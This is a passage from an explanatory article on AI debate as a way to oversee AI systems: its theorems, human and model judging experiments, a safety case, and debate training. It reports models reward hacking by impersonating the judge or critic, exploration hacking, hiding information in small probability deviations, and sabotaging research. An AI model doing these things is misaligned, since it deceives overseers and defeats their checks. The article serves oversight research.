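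A long proof is unstable. If each of 100 steps is 99 percent likely to be right and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. A one-point drop from certainty in each step has lowered the conclusion's probability by 63 points. If Bob instead believes that exactly one step is wrong but doesn't know which, each step is still 99 percent likely to be right, but the conclusion's probability falls to zero. The same one-point drop per step then lowers it by 100 points, so ρ is 100 for this proof.

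An argument that needs only a majority of its evidence to hold is much more robust than one that needs all of it. If three independent pieces of evidence are each 90 percent reliable, all three hold 73 percent of the time, but at least two hold 97 percent of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to switch sides, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. This argument therefore has ρ = 4, and an error of one point per study can change the conclusion's probability by at most four points, even if the errors are correlated. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. The proof uses a majority-voting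 method from the mathematician John von Neumann. A judge would still have to know that the evidence is independent, which it may not be if, for example, three papers from one laboratory relied on the same faulty instrument.

For an argument of d rounds, the 2026 theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness*: if Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, however powerful Bob is.
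- *Soundness*: for every Alice there is a Bob who keeps Alice's average score to at most p/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η. Here p is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and η is an error term that shrinks as Bob's computing power grows.

The theorem requires stability only for completeness. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses, which makes debate less useful. Instability doesn't help false claims win, so it doesn't make debate less safe.

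Soundness comes with several conditions. The computation Bob needs grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by correcting the estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find one some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions and only for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds.

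The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by the conditional probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, whereas the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. These can differ greatly. In the 100-step proof, if exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 99 percent overall probability of being right, but the last has a probability of zero once the first 99 have turned out to be right. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 version. The acknowledgements in that version also thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs. Lean evidently helped, but people found this error, and only a complete formal proof would have been certain to expose it.

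### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes wrote that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been completeness, meaning telling long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated gets soundness automatically. Barnes also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

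In the physics debates of 2020, even a partly written honest argument contained about 30 claims. If the conclusion needs all of them, ρ is 30, and Bob can hide a complete lie in errors of about three percentage points per claim. An honest Alice would lose these debates under the new rules too.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. Barnes acknowledged that the human debaters of 2020 may have relied too little on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one.

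Irving agreed with Barnes and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so the next step was larger studies with people and data sets designed to test for it. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, was less ready to concede. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that such arguments threatened only completeness, and so should revise their views in light of the result. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the theorem shows only that an efficient Bob exists.

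Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments are available by holding debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. Barnes was right on the narrow point, because the theorem itself excludes the examples from 2020. How many important questions have stable arguments is an empirical question, and neither side had data on it.

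### The limits of stability

The three people who corrected the theorem later worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol that makes the role of stability clearer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents this protocol, drops Bob's probabilities. If Alice's argument is too sensitive, Bob demonstrates this and Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument.

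Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are lies and a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single lie could change the result, so Bob instead objects that the argument is too sensitive to error. Over d rounds, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024, so repeating the debate 5,000 times catches a lie more than 99 percent of the time. Checking every branch instead, with 99 subclaims per round, would take about 9.5 billion checks.

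Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, as it is in a second-price auction, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. Bob also doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers, because every such protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> answers. Within this model, therefore, no change to the rules can make debate work for the unstable arguments of 2020. The proof doesn't rule out Barnes's second hope, because it assumes Bob has no shortcut for recognising a flawed branch.

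The same barrier appears without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In its alternative, a single AI system proves its work to the judge. This is possible if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result, because the judge can then check a random sample of them. If the result tolerates errors in 1 percent of the answers, the judge has to check on the order of 100. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the system could adjust its record as it goes along, so it has to commit at the start to a kind of digital fingerprint of the record.

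Chen and colleagues also found a method for black boxes with a strong algebraic structure. This method may suit databases better than people. They cite a proof by other researchers that no single-prover method works for every computation, because the judge must check every answer when the result depends on all of them. A second debater is therefore most useful for arguments that depend on every step, if Alice can write them out and Bob can spot the error.

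*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defined *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's value and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a million gates.

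More generally, the problems that a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE, the class in the 2018 result. Proving that some efficiently solvable problem requires at least log n + 6 bits would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size, so the exact number of bits a problem needs may be very hard to establish. But the debaters are again assumed to have unlimited computing power, and every bit counts equally, whether it takes the judge a second or a week.

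### When the judge is wrong

These theorems define the right answer as the one that M would reach with full access to human judgement. If people are consistently wrong about something, a perfect debate efficiently reaches the same wrong answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models people as a function H that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, and explicitly assumes that "M(H) is safe". M can handle random errors by asking several people, but it must be designed to withstand systematic ones.

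Charlie Steiner, commenting on prover-estimator debate, gave the example of judges who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice chooses the wording of the subclaims, so she can make the judges' answers contradict each other. Bob then loses points either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that this was "a big issue".

A jury can be more accurate than a single judge if its members err independently. If each of 101 independent jurors is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all share a mistake, they are no better than one juror. Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this point in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports a relevant experiment. They also argued that a jury's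 average accuracy isn't enough, because what matters is its accuracy on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. They left open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

The experiment used AI judges instructed to hold certain beliefs, some of them false. When most judges on a panel of identical models shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly help. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent when the panels mixed different models and personas. In uniform panels, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent after deliberation, which may be chance. The debaters argued for fixed positions and couldn't search for the jury's weaknesses, so the experiment didn't test the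 worst case that concerned Voudouris and colleagues.

### Stating the right theorem

Writing a proof that a computer can check is not the main obstacle for theorems about debate, which are far smaller than some that have already been checked this way. In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a major result in group theory whose original proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson filled about 255 pages. The project took about six years.

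A proof checker can check that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check that the statement captures what its author meant. If someone defined stability so strictly that no argument satisfied it, completeness would be trivially true because it covered no arguments, and Lean would accept the proof. One safeguard is to prove small test cases alongside the main theorem, for example that the majority vote above has ρ = 4 and the 100-step proof has ρ = 100. A reader can check such results against common sense much more easily than a page of definitions.

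Mathematicians who formalise group theory can build on definitions that others have used and corrected for years. Game theory had far fewer such definitions in 2025. It was almost absent from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and only scattered attempts existed elsewhere. Irving wrote a new definition of probability distributions for the 2023 project because the library's version made the proofs awkward, and hoped that later results could reuse the basic setting. Before anyone can prove in Lean that honesty is an equilibrium of a debate game, somebody has to define the game, the strategies and the equilibrium, and then decide whether the judge in those definitions is enough like a person.

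## Does debate help a judge reach the right answer?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who can settle small questions correctly. Since 2022, researchers have been testing the modelling claim that real judges pick the true answer after hearing both sides. In the usual experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question after a debater has argued for each. The debaters are people or language models that argue as instructed. They aren't trained on the judge's verdicts, so these studies don't test the learning claim that such training makes models honest.

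### What to compare debate with

If judges answer 80 percent of questions correctly after a debate, the debate helped only if they would have done worse without it. The most common comparison is *consultancy*, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and so reward whatever sounds right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

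Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, which is more often than a chatbot is usually wrong. A judge who believes every consultant is therefore right 50 percent of the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75 percent of the time, the same judge is right 75 percent of the time without checking anything. A method that brings judges to 70 percent accuracy would then beat consultancy but lose to open consultancy.

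Researchers also compare debate with the judge answering alone, to see whether the debate adds anything to what the judge already knew. But if the debaters can quote a text the judge can't see, almost any honest quotation will help, so an improvement over the judge alone may come mostly from the quotations rather than the debate.

### Stories the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the whole text, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

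Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates and more skilled debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and the texts were science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. A debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

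Judges also erred for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46 percent of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expected the first kind of error to become rarer as debaters grew more skilled, and the second to become more common as consultants did. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

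In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models about the same kind of hidden text helped both people and weaker models pick the right answer. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested how much this depended on hiding the text. They ran about five million model calls on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but they called consultancy a weak baseline. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on tasks with a hidden text and made little or no difference on the others. On the hidden-text tasks, judges who could read the text did better than judges who were given a debate.

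Much of the early gain therefore probably came from the debaters' quotations. Quotations are useful, but the 2018 proposal was also meant to help judges who can see all the evidence and still can't work out the answer.

Another result from Kenton and colleagues is more encouraging. When consultants could choose their answer, the judge found them equally convincing whether they chose correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Rewards based on such debates would be less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes.

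### Critics and judges of different ability

When no text is hidden from the judge, debaters can help only if they know something the judge doesn't or reason better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when this happens. A model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

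The score was *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
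| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic than it had with the earlier prompt.

In every pair, the debater could solve more problems than the judge, but debate helped only where the critic was also better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict. It had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

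*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of a critic helping. A program had to build a tree, a branching diagram with n points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when all the other points hang directly from the root, because the root's subtree then has n points and the other n − 1 subtrees have one point each. The proposer's program rejected s only if it was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would attempt to build this tree, although the smallest possible sum is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

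In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the code handled zero separately, which it didn't, and accepted the program.

Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases after seeing only the opening statements. A single independent critique therefore worked about as well as the full exchange, with less computation. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the experiment was closer to peer review than to the zero-sum game proposed in 2018. Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a general rule. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Their judges tended to accept a plausible argument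 when both debaters were wrong.

Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also discusses this idea. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers some support. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability had no visible effect on how often they won.

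Debaters can be too weak as well, especially at lying. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot studies in which five people with no programming experience judged what a piece of code would output. They were right in 80 percent of the debates in both pilots, compared with 100 percent of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90 percent in the second. This is weak evidence that adding a second debater does harm, because each figure comes from only ten sessions and the dishonest consultants argued very badly. One had to argue that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with the word "I", and appealed to a "unique, conceptual logic" in the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone.

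The team dropped the project but did not regard it as evidence against debate. High accuracy under consultancy suggests that a lone liar can't fool the judge, in which case the experiment hasn't created the problem that debate is meant to solve.

### What the judge already believes

Judges usually have an opinion before the debate starts. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded participants' opinions before any debate. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the 507 participants started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. In the main debate condition, each participant chose between two specific statements,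 read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which may be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The two groups ended about nine points apart, a smaller difference than the debate group's gain alone suggests. The 507 participants were divided among five conditions, and the percentages imply that the main debate result rests on about 92 of them.

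Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the participants and took each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3 percent. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

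Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about what guessing would give. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts and had little to gain.

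Some model judges were told to hold a particular belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its assigned belief was true, but its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent if the belief was false. Given both sides, it apparently chose the one it had been told to favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with its accuracy rising from 4 to 20 percent when its assigned belief was false. The judges were told both to keep to their assigned perspective and to change their minds for good reasons, so the experiment may partly measure how models handle conflicting instructions. In panels of three judges using the same model, a judge in the minority gave way 54 percent of the time, and requiring consensus lowered overall accuracy.

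*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped, on two subjects about which people hold stronger views, COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study gained less than the judges in their own, but started from a higher level.

Judges may also trust a model when it is wrong because they know it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, with open consultancy as the baseline. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who could talk to it freely were right 69 percent of the time, rising to 73 percent for those who also read a one-turn debate. Even the debate group did no better than if they had copied the model's answers.

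The main experiment shows a difficulty for any method that relies on human judges, although it did not use debate. The 106 participants each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. This group got 73 percent right, the other group 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone 75 percent.

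In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of a clear contradiction as confirmation. GPT-4's suggestions were part of the problem. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On questions of general knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered wrongly. Many participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. That would improve their scores without any of the scrutiny that oversight requires, and it would stop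 helping once the model knew more than the person about everything. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 90 percent of the time and the judge always believes it. The judge is then 90 percent accurate, better than in most debate experiments, but provides no oversight, because it would believe the model's lies too.

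They propose the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>

Here p<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations, so a persuasive consultant can raise both. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, they come from the same transcript, and the judge can't find both answers likely.

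With this measure, researchers can compare debate with quite different methods without deciding in advance how often a consultant should lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released software for doing so and ran a small demonstration on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because questioning the consultant gave it more opportunity to mislead. The number of turns made no significant difference, as in the experiment without rebuttals. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the problems may have been too simple, since the theory predicts that extra turns help only on harder ones.

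The benchmark still depends on models that lie when told to, and such models may argue differently from one that has learned to deceive. It also requires questions with known answers.

### How reliable should a judge be?

Barnes and Irving discussed the standard for such experiments in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post about prover-estimator debate. Barnes wanted informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and thought the test should be whether those judges get the right answer "with very high reliability". Researchers who look for a statistically significant advantage over a baseline need many debates, so they can devote few resources to each one and have to keep it shallow.

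A study needs about 260 debates and 260 consultancies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 84 and 74 percent accuracy. If each takes an hour, that is more than 500 hours of judging. Showing that a set of rules is not highly reliable can be much quicker. If the rules limited liars to one win in ten, a practised liar would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning five debates in a row, so five straight wins would be strong evidence that the rules don't meet that limit.

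In 2020, OpenAI's team aimed for more than 90 percent accuracy. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment came fairly close, at 84 percent, but those in Carro and colleagues' experiment were far below it, at 57.6 percent. Carro and colleagues' judges were online workers who read at most 600 words of debate, which is the kind of shallow test Barnes had in mind. Still, outsiders can check a significant difference from the data, which is an advantage over the 2020 team's worked examples.

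Irving agreed about the high standard, and had already called the later studies too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. More participants alone would not fix this. Most of these studies used free-form debates, in which debaters write what they like within a length limit, although the 2020 team had abandoned that format because liars could evade questions. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The tasks also gave liars little room to obfuscate, since a few passages usually settle a question about a short story and one counterexample is enough to reject a program. The consultants in Michael and colleagues' study could hide evidence because the judges couldn't read the text, but an honest opponent with the same text could have quoted the missing passage.

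Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their format. If so, their gains are no evidence that debate can overcome it. Code could still provide a test. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a proposed program change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The change is probably full of bugs, but neither its author nor a reviewer may know where they are. An experiment on obfuscation would need many tasks like this, with errors that the researchers know about but the debaters can't easily find. The debaters would also need a strong incentive to exploit those errors.

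## Does training on debate do what the theory predicts?

The experiments on judges left out the central step of the 2018 proposal, which was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

The first attempts to train debaters used the same kind of reading-comprehension questions as the early judging studies. Ansh Radhakrishnan's attempt in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement. In both projects the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one, so the results can't show whether a model that picks its own answer learns to pick the true one.

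### From a theorem to a deployed system

A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Their imagined system does AI research for the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the system could sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The developers train the system on debate beforehand and continue this training while it works.

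The argument has four main claims, and the theorems about debate support only parts of it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy | A proof that efficient debaters exist; signs that training has levelled off; a guarantee that the model isn't avoiding winning strategies | Existence proved under restrictive conditions; levelling off testable; guarantee open |
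| At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument; trials of human judges | Proved for stable arguments; judges testable; how often arguments are stable open |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued debate training with frequent updates | Testable once a system exists |
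| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Partly testable, by threat modelling |

Buhl and colleagues had little evidence for the learning claim, that training reaches an equilibrium. They cite a result that computers can quickly solve games like debate when a table can list every option, but a language model could write far too many things to list. Training could also settle on a mediocre strategy. Worse, a model could prevent training from changing it by never trying certain strategies, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might hide a good objection from humans by never raising it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a safeguard against this a major gap. In later experiments with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weak judges and long debates can both slow the training meant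 to remove deliberate underperformance.

The claim about harm depends on how low the error rate is. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. An error rate of 0.1 percent allows one bad action on average, but 1 percent allows ten, enough for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile system would use each error as harmfully as it could, so an error rate that would be excellent for a chatbot may be too high.

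They also define honesty as giving correct answers, which leaves room for harm by other means. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice states a probability at each step. When K is 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600. If the true probability is 0.750, Alice can therefore say 0.749 or 0.751 without losing, and her choice can carry information about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. They propose checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, but this gives the judge more work and limits only this way of passing information.

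### A critic in training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the learning claim so far. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acts as the judge and its verdicts are the reward. The usual problem is *reward hacking*, where the model in training scores well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task. The team at Google DeepMind tested whether a debate opponent would prevent this.

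The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The generator, Alice, writes a solution, and the critic, Bob, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. It votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

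The judge solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where an answer checker replaced the judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
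|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the correct answers raised the peak by 4.67 percentage points, before rounding. Adding Bob raised it by 2.11 points, which Kenton and colleagues describe as recovering 45 percent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because the top figure comes from a single training run. If that figure were one point higher or lower, the share would be 37 or 57 percent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

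Accuracy after the peak matters more. Without Bob, it fell while Alice's reward kept rising. With Bob, it levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there. The researchers could locate each peak only because they had the correct answers. Someone training a model to do open-ended research wouldn't have them and would see only the reward, which doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. With debate, that person could stop training at almost any late point and lose little accuracy.

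Transcripts show that, without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, as though someone had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but did not learn to impersonate the judge or Bob.

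Tricks like these may also be easier to learn than mathematics. A phrase that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next, whereas a method for counting permutations helps only with certain problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this explains another of their results. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the reward from the judge carried over fairly well.

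Two other remedies failed, so not just any added structure would have helped. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, hacking began sooner. A critique helped, and letting Alice rebut the critique helped more, almost restoring the accuracy of debate under the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal. This fits the theory's prediction that weaker judges need more rounds, though a three-turn game is still far from the long recursive debates in the proofs.

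In another test, a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training Alice did so, at one point writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The reward then overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy climbed to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than a tendency acquired through training.

Keeping the judge more capable than the model would not eliminate judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school mathematics without a critic. The judge was at least as large as the model it supervised in 11 of the 12 pairings, and hacking still occurred. One model's accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent while the share of its answers accepted by a judge three times its size rose from 68 to 100 percent. A much larger judge accepted a solution whose last line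 gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues had written that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap in ability affects how soon hacking appears. In both, it appeared sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger lead over the model. The extent of the hacking depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, but the results suggest that developers should measure a judge's errors directly instead of relying on its size.

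### What the critic learned

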